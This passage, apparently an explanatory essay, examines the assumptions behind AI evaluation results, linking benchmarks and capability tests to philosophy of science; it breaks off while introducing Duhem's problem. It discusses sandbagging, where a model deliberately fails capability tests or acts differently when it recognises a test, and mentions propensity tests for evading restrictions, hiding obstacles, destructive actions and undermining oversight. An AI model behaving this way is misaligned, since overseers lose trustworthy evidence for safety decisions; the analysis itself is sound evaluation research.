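# Assumptions that make AI evaluation results interpretable, and which of them can be tested

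## From a score to a claim

An AI evaluation puts an AI system through set tasks or situations and records what it does. The record may be a percentage of correct answers, a count of completed jobs, or a transcript of how the system behaved in a staged situation. People usually want the record so they can judge a broader claim, such as that the system reasons well, that it could help somebody build a weapon, or that a company can safely release it. None of these claims follows from the record alone. Each also depends on background assumptions, which must be true for the record to support the claim but which the record does not itself establish.

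### Three kinds of evaluation

The most familiar kind of AI evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study that *Philosophy of Science* accepted in August 2026, trace the practice to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. AI researchers had promised DARPA a great deal. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students a single summer to build a large part of an artificial visual system. After years of disappointment, DARPA needed a way to tell whether the projects it funded were making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what became the Common Task Framework, which combined a concrete problem, public data for building a solution, and scoring on data that the builders had not seen. Modern benchmarks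 add a public leaderboard. In MNIST, one of the best known, a program must identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. Current methods get about 99.87% right, and researchers regard the problem as solved.

A benchmark score is good for ranking systems but less useful for finding out what a system can do. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* notes that a system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but neither score shows how capable either system is in itself.

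Changing the mix of easy and hard questions would also change both numbers, but according to *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), a reported capability should not depend on that mix.

A capability evaluation therefore tests what a system can do when the testers make it try. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (displaying it successfully). Testers can observe only performance, so they work on elicitation, which means getting the system to show the most it can do through prompting, tools or further training. How well this works depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model (the trained program at the core of a system such as ChatGPT) tools, memory and instructions during a test.

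A propensity evaluation tests what a system tends to do when it could do otherwise. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the best allocation but fail to do so because it favours one gender or age group.

They also argue that abilities and tendencies need different mathematics. Item response theory, the standard statistical model in educational testing, gives the probability of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply success gives way to failure as difficulty rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability always raises the probability of success. But too much of a tendency such as caution can do as much damage as too little, so Romero-Alvarado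 and colleagues give each task a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. They multiply two curves, σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. The resulting curve rises and then falls, and success is likely only between the limits.

Suppose a system that prefers red must pick the pot that holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to produce the wrong answer, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the method from four tendencies to 28, including risk aversion, competitiveness and need for power.

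Developers' own propensity tests are usually closer to daily work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a December 2026 post, describes tests of whether its GPT-6.2 models get around explicit restrictions, hide from users what kept them from finishing a task, or take destructive actions. OpenAI calls these tests proxies because nobody can put a model into every environment it might encounter.

### Who runs evaluations, and what rests on them

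Developers test their own models and publish the results in system cards, documents that describe a model and its risks. Outside bodies also test them, including the research organisations METR and Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute. Occasionally, competitors test each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's public models. The tests looked at propensities such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and self-preservation, and at the capability to undermine safety evaluations and oversight.

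Evaluation results can determine whether a company continues developing a model or deploys it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels: "High", which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", which could open new ones. A system that reaches High must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. In August 2026, internal evaluations suggested that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security controls. By November, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains, the company required a safety review before a model could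 move to the next stage of development, and it was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Regulators rely on evaluations as well. The European Union's Code of Practice is one way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. They must consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, and repeat the process until the risk is acceptable. The European Commission could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, for instance by recalling a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

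### Measurement plus assumptions

How does a number come to support decisions of this size? Freiesleben and Zezulka answer with a short formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measurement of a set of models F, A is the additional assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. M(F) and A together imply I, but M(F) alone generally does not. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2025) make a similar point from within machine learning when they argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what being capable at the task means.

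Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish five inferences and attach conditions to each.

| Inference | What it claims | Conditions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model will do as well on new data of the same kind as it did on the test data | The test data are independent of the model; the items are independent draws from one distribution; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It will do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is robust across related problems and data; scores under one metric are informative about scores under others |
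| Conceptualization | It will do as well on the task itself, of which any benchmark is only one version | The problem describes the task; the data represent the task's classes; the metric reflects success at the task |
| Predictability | The best score among a set of models is the best that any model could reach | The models are diverse enough and the dataset large enough; the data include the relevant features |
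| Decision | Somebody should act on the score according to a given rule | The rule reflects the costs and benefits; it is fair across subgroups; it has no harmful systemic effects |

Generalization is the inference that statisticians understand best. It goes from the score, which is an average error over the test items, to the average error over the whole population those items came from. If the three conditions hold, the first average approaches the second as the number of items grows, by the law of large numbers. Every further inference adds conditions, so a claim about the task itself already rests on eight. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and weaker versions will sometimes do.

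Their two case studies are ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising images, and the Fragile Families Challenge, which shows the whole sequence. In the 2017 challenge, 160 teams used survey data on some 4,200 American families to predict outcomes when the children were fifteen, including school grades, material hardship in the household and lay-offs. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models reached 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. Researchers began to ask whether life outcomes are unpredictable in principle.

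The generalization step is well supported, because the organisers scored the models on a wave of the survey that was not yet public, so no team could have fitted its model to the answers. Extrapolation is less well supported. Studies of reoffending and long-term unemployment also find low predictability, but one study of people in their forties reached 0.53 for hourly wages. Conceptualization is also open to question, because the survey concentrated on births to unmarried parents in large cities and adolescence is a volatile age from which to judge life outcomes in general.

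The predictability step is the weakest. The teams tried a wide range of methods, but they had only 4,242 families to learn from and 12,942 recorded features per family, which is very little data for so many variables. The survey also missed important information. When Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the children and their families, they found one pupil whose unexpectedly good grades owed much to a strong social network outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the contest supports the claim that predictions from the data typically available will often beat chance but very probably remain poor, and not the broader claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Whether a public authority should use such predictions to allocate help is a separate question, which has its own conditions about fairness and side effects.

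### Validity belongs to the interpretation

Freiesleben and Zezulka take their approach from psychological and educational testing, especially Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). Validity here means the degree to which evidence and argument support a stated interpretation or use of a score. On Kane's view, it makes no sense to call a test valid without specifying the interpretation or use. The same score on a spelling test may support a claim about a child's spelling but not about the child's intelligence.

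In Kane's method, an evaluator first sets out the intended claim and every condition it depends on (the interpretation or use argument), then examines those conditions (the validity argument). The evaluator gathers evidence for and against the conditions and narrows the claim to what the evidence supports. Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, where one failing span can stop the crossing even if the others are sound, so it makes sense to look for the weakest condition first.

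OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state which claim their test is meant to support and choose the harness to suit it. If the claim is that one model outperforms another, both models should run under the same conditions. If the claim is about the most a model can do, a shared harness may lack a feature the model needs, in which case the score will understate its capability. The same run can therefore be good evidence for a comparison but poor evidence of the model's maximum capability. The playbook leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about propensities.

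Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject this view. They hold that a test is valid if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in the scores. Validity is then a fact about the test and doesn't depend on what anyone concludes from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two views are compatible, taking Borsboom's as an account of what measurement is and Kane's as an account of how to justify a conclusion.

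### An invented example: forty tasks, no successes

The following case is invented, and simpler than any real one. A developer worries that its new model may have a dangerous skill, such as breaking into protected computer networks. The developer assembles 40 tasks to represent the skill. The model attempts all of them and completes none. The developer concludes that the model lacks the skill and is safe to release.

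For that conclusion to follow, all of this must hold:

- The scoring is right. The tasks were possible to complete, and the scorer would have registered a success had there been one.
- The 40 tasks are a fair sample of the tasks that call for the skill, and not, say, an unusually hard selection.
- The tasks measure the skill, so that a model that had it would complete at least some of them.
- The testers made the model try. They gave it adequate tools, instructions and time, and it was not sandbagging, which is to say deliberately underperforming.
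- The model behaves the same in use as it did under test, including when it can tell the two apart.
- The developer has missed no other danger.

The developer has drawn two conclusions. The first, that the model lacks the skill, depends on the assumptions about scoring, the sample, measurement and effort. The second, that the model is safe to release, depends on all of these and also on how the model behaves in use and on the absence of other dangers. Freiesleben and Zezulka's table has no separate row for the assumption about effort. The table was developed from prediction problems such as image classification, where there is no reason to expect a model to underperform deliberately.

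If one of the assumptions is false, it does not follow that the model is dangerous. A model that failed 40 broken tasks could be as harmless as its developer believes, but the test would give the developer no grounds for that belief.

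## How philosophers separate presuppositions from results

The developer in the forty-task example cannot use the forty failures to show that the model was trying, because a model that lacked the skill and one that hid it would both fail every task. The developer has to assume the model was trying before treating the failures as evidence about its skill. Philosophers of science call such an assumption a presupposition. They disagree about whether presuppositions form a special class of statement and about what could justify holding one.

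### What a presupposition is

Hugh Gauch, a crop scientist at Cornell University who also writes on scientific method, defines a presupposition in *Science's presuppositions* (Gauch, 2012) as a belief that somebody needs in order to reach a particular conclusion but cannot possibly prove. Collecting evidence, the ordinary way to prove something, cannot prove a presupposition because presuppositions "precede and empower evidence".

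His example, in *Science, Worldviews, and Education* (2009), is a coin and a cup with a lid. Someone tosses the coin out of the experimenter's sight, puts it in the cup if it lands heads, and puts it elsewhere if it lands tails. The experimenter lifts the lid and sees a coin. Write S for "the experimenter sees a coin in the cup" and E for "there is a coin in the cup". The whole argument is then:

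S

S → E

therefore E

In Gauch's example, the evidence (S) is that the experimenter sees a coin in the cup, and the conclusion (E) is that the coin is there. The presupposition is "if S, then E", meaning that in ordinary circumstances what people see is there. Logic licenses the step from these two premises to E. Gauch thinks that every scientific conclusion needs evidence, presuppositions and logic. The presupposition allows the experimenter to reach a conclusion at all, and the evidence determines whether it is "coin" or "no coin". Had the cup been empty, the experimenter would have relied on the same trust in eyesight to conclude the opposite. Gauch infers that nobody can presuppose something and also conclude it without reasoning in a circle.

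Simple probability shows why the rule holds here. Let A be the assumption that the experimenter's eyes are accurate, and suppose that if A is false they report "coin" or "no coin" at random, half the time each. The coin is fair, so accurate eyes will see it in the cup half the time, and random eyes will report it just as often. The probability of a sighting, S, is therefore the same whether or not A is true: P(S | A) = P(S | not A) = 1/2. Seeing the coin doesn't change the probability of A, but the conclusion still depends on A. If the experimenter gives A a probability of a, the probability that the coin is really there, given the sighting, is a + (1 − a)/2. This is 1 if a is 1, 0.95 if a is 0.9, and 0.5 if a is 0, which is the same as before looking.

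Suppose someone also reaches into the cup on every trial. If touch is accurate, it will agree with accurate eyes every time and with random eyes half the time. Each agreement therefore doubles the odds on A, and ten in a row multiply them by 1,024. The experimenter now has evidence for the assumption about eyesight, but that evidence depends on touch being accurate.

Gauch's own example does not quite fit his definition, because somebody can check whether eyes are accurate in this experiment. Gauch mainly has in mind a far more general belief, that the physical world exists and that people can understand it, and nobody can check that belief in this way.

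Philosophers have also used the word "presupposition" for different relations, and van Woudenberg (2017), in *Presuppositions of (human movement) science*, distinguishes four. In the first, "John was at home this morning" presupposes "Somebody was at home this morning" because if nobody was at home, John was not. In the second, which goes back to P. F. Strawson, "The present king of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king because without one the sentence is neither true nor false. The third involves activities. Playing tennis presupposes that rackets can hit balls because nobody can coherently play while denying it. The fourth concerns justification. Someone who believes that Susan is insecure based on a Rorschach test, which asks people what they see in inkblots, presupposes that the test is a reliable guide to personality. If it is not, Susan may still be insecure, but that person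 has lost their reason for believing it.

The Rorschach case is the closest to AI evaluation, since Susan is in the same position as the model that failed forty broken tasks. But defining presuppositions by loss of justification is too broad. The belief about Susan would also lose its justification if the tester had invented her answers, and her answers are evidence rather than a presupposition. Adding Gauch's rule gives a narrower definition, in which a presupposition of an inquiry is a background assumption that the inquirer relies on to gather or interpret the evidence, and which that evidence therefore cannot independently support. Someone else may still find other evidence for the assumption, as the person who reached into the cup did.

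The coin experiment also helps to separate presuppositions from other kinds of statement. Suppose the experimenter wants to know how the coin landed.

| Kind of statement | Its role in the inquiry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Any statement from which an argument draws its conclusion | "I saw a coin in the cup" |
| Presupposition | The inquirer relies on it to gather or read the evidence, which therefore cannot independently support it | "What I see in the cup is there" |
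| Auxiliary hypothesis | An empirical statement that links the hypothesis to a prediction, and that another study could test | "My partner puts the coin in the cup only after heads" |
| Working hypothesis | A guess that guides the inquiry and that the inquiry sets out to test | "The coin landed heads", before anyone lifts the lid |
| Convention | A choice of rule or definition, neither true nor false | "The side with the portrait is heads" |
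| Result | A statement that the evidence supports over its rivals | "The coin landed heads", after the experimenter has looked |

These kinds overlap because each describes a role a statement can play, and one statement can play several. A presupposition becomes a premise when somebody writes it into the argument. The auxiliary hypothesis about the partner is also a presupposition of this experiment, since seeing a coin cannot show that the partner followed the rule, although filming the partner could.

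### Hume's circle

Is there any assumption for which no camera exists? The standard candidate is the uniformity of nature, the principle that cases nobody has observed resemble the cases that people have. David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, asked what supports the step from one to the other. His example is bread. It has nourished people so far, and they expect the next loaf to do the same. His argument runs as follows:

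1. "This bread has always nourished me" and "similar bread will nourish me" are different propositions. To get from one to the other, a reasoner needs a linking principle, that the future will conform to the past.
2. Any argument for that principle is either a demonstration, whose conclusion nobody can deny without contradiction, or an argument from experience about matters of fact.
3. No demonstration can establish it, because there is no contradiction in the course of nature changing. Anyone can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt.
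4. Arguments from experience rest on relations of cause and effect. People learn these only from experience, and every conclusion from experience supposes that the future will conform to the past.
5. An argument from experience for the principle therefore takes the principle for granted.
6. So no argument of either sort supports the principle.

Hume wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, but he wanted to know what gives it that authority. In the next section of the book, he attributed it to custom, or habit. This troubled others, including Bertrand Russell, who thought that if nobody can solve Hume's problem, there is "no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*).

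Statistical inference also relies on Hume's principle. Hume was puzzled that a hundred matching trials should persuade people of something that one trial does not, when none of the hundred differs from the one. A statistician can explain this by the law of large numbers, but the law assumes independent draws from one distribution. To apply the estimate to the next case, the statistician must also assume that the case comes from the same distribution, which is a narrower form of Hume's principle. Freiesleben and Zezulka include this assumption in their conditions for generalizing from a benchmark score.

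The argument in step 5, "nature has been uniform so far, so it will go on being uniform", is circular even though its conclusion is not one of its premises. Van Woudenberg calls such arguments epistemically circular, meaning that a person can accept the premises, or draw the conclusion from them, only by already relying on what the conclusion states. His example is an argument for the reliability of perception: I perceived an ape and there was an ape, I perceived a bear and there was a bear, and so on. The argument is circular because someone has to rely on perception to establish that the ape or the bear was there.

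Some philosophers have thought that circularity of this kind is harmless. One reply to Hume listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* is Max Black's attempt to show that induction can support itself. The usual objection is that bad rules can support themselves too, so self-support doesn't show which rules to trust. For example, the rule "expect whatever has failed before to succeed next time" has failed nearly every time, so according to the rule itself, it should succeed next time.

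Van Woudenberg argues that science presupposes the reliability of our faculties, such as perception, but not the reliability of measuring instruments, because scientists can calibrate an instrument by means that do not involve it. The contrast is right in principle, but his example is a poor one. He cites the Wingate test, a measure of muscular power over a short effort, whose test-retest reliability is 0.91 out of a possible 1. That figure compares results from repeated uses of the same test, so a test that was consistently wrong could score just as well. Calibration requires comparison with something else, and early thermometer makers had little to compare their thermometers with except other thermometers.

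The uniformity principle also differs from particular uniformities. Anyone can test whether bread from a particular bakery nourishes people, and one bad loaf would show that it does not always. A bad loaf would hardly refute the general principle, since scientists would look for a deeper regularity that covers both the good and the bad loaves, such as the effect of a fungus in the flour. Nelson Goodman later showed that the principle does not determine which regularities to expect to continue. Most of an AI evaluator's assumptions are closer to the claim about the bakery than to the general principle.

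### Collingwood and Wittgenstein

In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood distinguished propositions from presuppositions, which led him to think that Hume had asked a nonsensical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006) explains the distinction. Propositions answer questions and are true or false, while presuppositions make questions arise. Someone who points at a length of cord and asks "What is that thing for?" presupposes that it is for something. The question arises even if the cord has no purpose, or if the speaker doesn't believe it has one, much as an argument can be valid when its premises are false. Collingwood inferred that a statement has no truth value when it serves as a presupposition.

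Collingwood called a statement a relative presupposition if it gives rise to one question but can also be the answer to another. A physician who prescribes aspirin to make a patient sweat presupposes that aspirin has this effect, and later research could show that it doesn't. An absolute presupposition gives rise to questions but is never an answer to one. The physician also presupposes that a cause is something people can produce or prevent, and thereby produce or prevent its effect. No medical finding could overturn this, because a doctor who gave it up would no longer be practising medicine.

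Collingwood illustrates the point with a car that stops on a steep hill. One passer-by, a physicist, explains that the top of a hill is farther from the centre of the earth than the bottom, so the car needs more power to climb. Another, from the Automobile Association, holds up a loose cable and says the car is running on three cylinders. The explanations don't conflict, because they answer questions that arise from different notions of cause. If the driver could flatten hills by stamping on them, the hill would also be the right answer to the practical question.

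Collingwood treats the uniformity of nature as an absolute presupposition of empirical science, so on his view, asking whether it is true or what evidence supports it mistakes it for a proposition. But Hume described intelligible worlds in which nature is not uniform, where trees flourish in December and decay in May. If "nature is uniform" would be false in those worlds, it is hard to see why it should lack a truth value in ours. Collingwood has shown that a presupposition can give rise to questions without being true, but it doesn't follow that it is neither true nor false. That inference would be dangerous in AI evaluation, where the presupposition "the model was trying" gives rise to the question "how capable is it?" and may well be false.

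Collingwood's book is also ambiguous about how permanent absolute presuppositions are. Some parts treat them as the logical conditions of a kind of inquiry, such as medicine or history. Other parts treat metaphysics as the historical study of what particular people took for granted at particular times. For example, Collingwood wrote that Newton's physics presupposed that some events have causes, Kant's that all events do, and Einstein's that none do. On either reading, a statement is a presupposition because of its role, not its content.

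Ludwig Wittgenstein reached a similar view in *On Certainty*, responding to G. E. Moore, who had held up his hands, said "Here is one hand, and here is another", and offered this as proof that an external world exists. Wittgenstein doubted that this proved anything. "The game of doubting itself presupposes certainty", he wrote, and he compared the certainties to hinges, which have to stay put if a door is to turn. For example, someone can check a long multiplication by doing it again, but they can't check their own sanity or their understanding of the numerals that way, because each repetition relies on both.

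Wittgenstein's hinges are often ordinary statements, such as that he had never been on the moon. He held that this was as certain to him as any grounds he could give for it, so grounds would add nothing. In about 1950, he was equally sure that nobody else had been there. *On Certainty* was published in 1969, the year people first walked on the moon. He expected hinges to move, so the landing counts less against his view than it might seem to. He also compared hinges to a river bed, which guides the water but shifts over time, and remarked that people may treat the same proposition as something to test at one time and as a rule for testing at another. He did not explain when it is reasonable to move a hinge.

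### Principles that change with the theory

Physics offers well-studied examples of such a change. Immanuel Kant had held that certain principles, including those of Euclidean geometry, are a priori, or knowable without appeal to experience, because nobody could experience objects without them. General relativity made this difficult to maintain, since it describes space and time with a non-Euclidean geometry. In *The Theory of Relativity and A Priori Knowledge* (1920), Hans Reichenbach responded by separating two ideas that Kant had combined, that an a priori principle is valid for all time and that it helps to constitute the objects of a science by fixing what the symbols in its equations refer to. He rejected the first idea but kept the second. He called constitutive principles axioms of coordination, because they connect mathematics with things in the world, and distinguished them from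 axioms of connection, which are ordinary empirical laws.

Michael Friedman revived this idea in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001), with Newton's physics as his main example. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. To test it, an astronomer calculates the accelerations these forces should produce and compares them with the planets' motions. But acceleration is always relative to a frame of reference, and a planet that accelerates relative to the sun may be at rest relative to a platform moving with it. Newton's laws of motion specify which frames to use, those in which a body free of forces moves in a straight line at constant speed. Without the laws of motion, "the moon accelerates towards the earth at this rate" has no definite content, and no observation could count for or against the law of gravitation.

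In general relativity, other principles make testing possible. Physicists assume that freely falling bodies follow the straightest available paths through a curved spacetime, which lets them test Einstein's equations for how matter produces the curvature. Friedman concludes that some principles are preconditions of testing, but only relative to a theory. He also describes how a statement can change its status. By 1905, physicists had failed to detect any effect of the earth's motion on the speed of light. Einstein made this experimental finding part of the definition of what it means for distant events to happen at the same time.

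If each framework sets its own standards of testing, as this account holds, it is unclear how anyone could have a good reason to move from one to another. Friedman has two answers. First, the new framework usually contains the old one as an approximation, as Einstein's theory contains Newton's laws for slow bodies and weak gravity. Second, philosophical argument makes the new framework intelligible before anyone has evidence for it, as two centuries of dispute about absolute and relative motion did for Einstein's proposal. The first answer explains the continuity between frameworks better than it explains why anyone would choose the new one, because its advocates can see the approximation only after they have worked the new framework out.

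### Carnap's frameworks and Quine's reply

Rudolf Carnap took a simpler view, on which the choice is entirely practical. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), he separated questions asked within a linguistic framework from questions about the framework as a whole. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is an internal question, which the rules of arithmetic settle. When a philosopher asks in earnest, "Do numbers really exist?", the question is external, and Carnap thought it had no true or false answer. In his view, people have to decide whether to talk in terms of numbers, and should judge by how fruitful, simple and efficient such talk turns out to be.

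The distinction carries over easily to evaluation. Item response theory, which describes each model by a single ability θ, is such a framework. Whether one model has a higher θ than another is an internal question that test data can answer. Whether to describe models by a single number at all looks like an external question, but data seem relevant to it too. If models that do well on easy items keep failing hard ones, while models that do badly on easy items succeed on hard ones, researchers will start to think that one number is the wrong description, and they will regard this as a finding.

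W. V. Quine made the general form of this objection in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He started from Pierre Duhem's point that scientists test hypotheses in groups, so a failed prediction does not show which hypothesis is false. Quine extended this to all of a person's beliefs, which he pictured as a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When experience conflicts with these beliefs, people can revise them in many ways. They can keep any statement if they make drastic enough changes elsewhere. They could also have reason to give up any statement, even a law of logic, and some physicists and philosophers had already proposed revising one such law to simplify quantum mechanics. Carnap held that simplicity and convenience guide only the choice of framework, but Quine argued that they also guide the choice between ordinary hypotheses. He therefore saw no sharp line between framework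 principles and other beliefs, only a difference in how reluctant people are to revise them.

Friedman replies that reluctance is irrelevant. The law of gravitation depends on the laws of motion for its content, but not vice versa, and this would still be true if physicists were equally reluctant to give up either.

Quine and Friedman each seem to be partly right. Quine's argument counts against any fixed list of statements that experience could never lead us to revise, and the history of physics supports him. Friedman's argument shows that some statements depend on others within a particular inquiry, which Quine's picture of a fabric tends to hide. An evaluator needs only this point about dependence. Saying that the forty-task test presupposes effort describes how the test works and implies nothing about whether that assumption could ever be revised.

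### What could justify a presupposition

If inquirers have another way to check an assumption, they can gather the evidence. The philosophical difficulty is with assumptions for which evidence seems unavailable. For these, Gauch appeals to common sense. He starts with a statement that nobody sincerely denies, such as "Moving cars are hazardous to pedestrians", and asks what anyone who accepts it has already assumed. The answer will include a physical world that people can partly understand, which is all that science needs. This does not refute a sceptic, and Gauch does not claim that it does. *Science's Presuppositions* (Gauch, 2002), which gives an earlier version of the argument, adds that scientists can justify these presuppositions once and for all, whereas they have to find new evidence for each inquiry. That may be right for the existence of the physical world, but nobody has comparable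 common sense about whether a language model is trying, and a conclusion about one model would not cover its successor.

The philosopher Crispin Wright argues that people can be entitled to accept some things without any evidence. His example is Moore's argument from the existence of his hands to the existence of an external world. Moore's experience supports "here is a hand" only if he already accepts that there is an external world, so the argument is valid but gives him no new reason to believe in one. Wright calls this failure of warrant transmission. In *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free?)* (2004), he asks what could then entitle Moore to accept the external world. One of his answers is that a person is entitled to trust a presupposition of an inquiry if there is no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions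 that were no more secure, and so on without end. Every inquiry has such presuppositions, so someone who insisted on evidence for them first would never begin. Wright therefore thinks it cannot be irrational to go ahead without it.

The main objection, which Wright discusses, is that an assumption accepted without evidence has some chance of being false, and this chance passes to every belief that rests on it. In the coin experiment, an experimenter who gives accurate eyesight a probability of 0.9 can be only 95% sure of the coin, however clearly it appears. Calling the assumption an entitlement does not change that figure. In a 2023 paper with Luca Moretti, Wright replies that people are entitled to ignore the possibility of a sceptical scenario, such as a demon who feeds them false experiences, and need not count that risk against their other beliefs. This is plausible for demons, since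 no action would protect anyone against them. But if an assumption's failure could let a dangerous model into use, permission to ignore the risk would help very little, because the harm would still occur.

In any case, Wright's conditions exclude most of what AI evaluators take for granted. An evaluator can investigate whether a scorer works, or whether a model is holding back, by methods more secure than simply assuming the answer. Such assumptions therefore fail the second condition, and Wright's entitlement does not cover them.

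Reichenbach took another approach to Hume's problem in the 1930s, most fully in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He accepted that nobody can show that induction will succeed, but argued that it will succeed if any method will, so a person who wants to predict has nothing to lose by using it.

Suppose someone wants to know how often an event happens in the long run. Let fₙ be the proportion of the first n trials in which it happens. The inductive rule is to estimate the long-run frequency as fₙ and correct the estimate as trials accumulate. If fₙ settles down to a limit p, then by the definition of a limit, for any margin of error, the rule's estimate will stay within that margin of p after some number of trials. If fₙ never settles, there is no long-run frequency, and every method of finding it fails. Even if a clairvoyant could still predict the individual events, the clairvoyant's record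 of success would itself have a stable frequency, and an inductive reasoner who kept count would learn to consult the clairvoyant.

The argument is sound, but it does not single out induction, because endlessly many other rules have the same guarantee. One such rule is "estimate fₙ + 20/n, capped at 1". The extra term shrinks toward zero as n grows, so this rule approaches the same limit. But after 40 attempts without a success, the inductive rule gives an estimated success rate of 0 and the rival gives 0.5. After 4,000 such attempts, the rival still gives 0.005. Reichenbach preferred the inductive rule because it is the simplest of the family, but its simplicity is no reason to think it is nearer the truth after 40 trials. The guarantee doesn't specify how many trials a rule needs to get close to the limit. Evaluators always stop after a finite number of trials, so they cannot use Reichenbach's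 argument to decide how far to trust their estimate.

### A criterion and two hard cases

None of these arguments removes the need for assumptions, but they suggest a workable way to sort them. Suppose an inquiry produces a record R, somebody draws a claim I from R, and A is an assumption. The claim depends on A if R would support I when A is true but not when A is false. If R was also about as likely to occur whether A was true or false, then R cannot support A, and A is a presupposition of that inquiry. A may still be testable, but testing it requires another record that is more likely if A is true than if A is false, and that the tester can interpret without relying on A.

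A statement can therefore be a presupposition in one study and a result in another. The distinction is also a matter of degree. If the transcripts of the forty attempts contained a remark by the model that it intended to fail, that would be strong evidence against the assumption that it was trying, so the absence of such a remark must be at least slight evidence for it. How much evidence depends on how likely a model that was holding back would be to reveal this in the transcripts, which cannot be determined from the transcripts themselves.

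The speed of light is a hard case from physics. To time a flash of light on its way from one place to another, an experimenter needs a clock at each end, and the clocks have to agree. Einstein's procedure of 1905 was to send a signal from the first clock at time t₁, reflect it off the second, and note its return at t₃. The experimenter then sets the second clock so that the reflection took place exactly halfway between. This assumes that light takes as long to go out as to come back. Reichenbach wrote the rule more generally:

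t₂ = t₁ + ε(t₃ − t₁), with ε anywhere between 0 and 1

Einstein chose ε = ½. If an experimenter chooses 0.6 instead, light travels out at about 0.83 times its usual speed and back at 1.25 times, and the round trip still takes the same time.

Anyone who sets the clocks by Einstein's rule presupposes that light travels at the same speed in both directions, so the clocks will show equal speeds whatever light does. The round-trip speed can be tested because measuring it needs only one clock. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tested whether the time for a round trip depends on its direction, and physicists have since repeated the test much more precisely without finding that it does. To test the one-way assumption, an experimenter might set two clocks side by side and carry one slowly to the far end. But this relies on the journey not upsetting the clock in a way that depends on its direction,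 and Reichenbach argued that the experimenter stipulates this too. He concluded that ε is a convention. In 1977 David Malament proved that, on certain assumptions, ½ is the only value of ε that can be defined purely from which events could influence which, but philosophers still disagree about what his proof shows. By the criterion, they are disagreeing about whether there is any record that a physicist could read without already having chosen ε. If there is none, ½ is a convention, though there are good reasons to choose it.

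The effort assumption is hard to classify for a different reason. For the forty tasks it is a presupposition, because a model that hides the skill well would almost certainly fail all forty, just as a model that lacks it would. But unlike the value of ε, it is also clearly a matter of fact, and other studies can provide evidence about it. Researchers might train the model further on similar tasks and see whether the skill appears faster than the model could have learned it. They would then be presupposing that they can tell a hidden skill from a newly learned one, which another study could examine.

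In the coin experiment, touch was a useful check on sight because a fault in the experimenter's eyes was unlikely to affect another person's fingers too. Studies of a model may not check each other in this way. Unlike light, whose speed does not change because somebody is measuring it, a model may behave differently when tested. If it recognises one study as a test, it may recognise the next one too and hold back in both. The studies would then agree for a reason unrelated to what the model can do, and their agreement would not double the odds that their shared conclusion is correct.

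## What it takes to test a background assumption

Anyone who checks one assumption has to rely on others, as the experimenter with the coin relied on touch to check eyesight. If a prediction fails, any of these assumptions could be wrong. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that logic alone cannot identify which one.

### Duhem's problem

A hypothesis rarely implies anything observable by itself. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, illustrates this with Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. To predict a planet's orbit from these laws, an astronomer has to add auxiliary hypotheses, such as that only gravity acts on the planets and that the sun is much heavier than they are. Write T for the theory, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliaries and O for the prediction:

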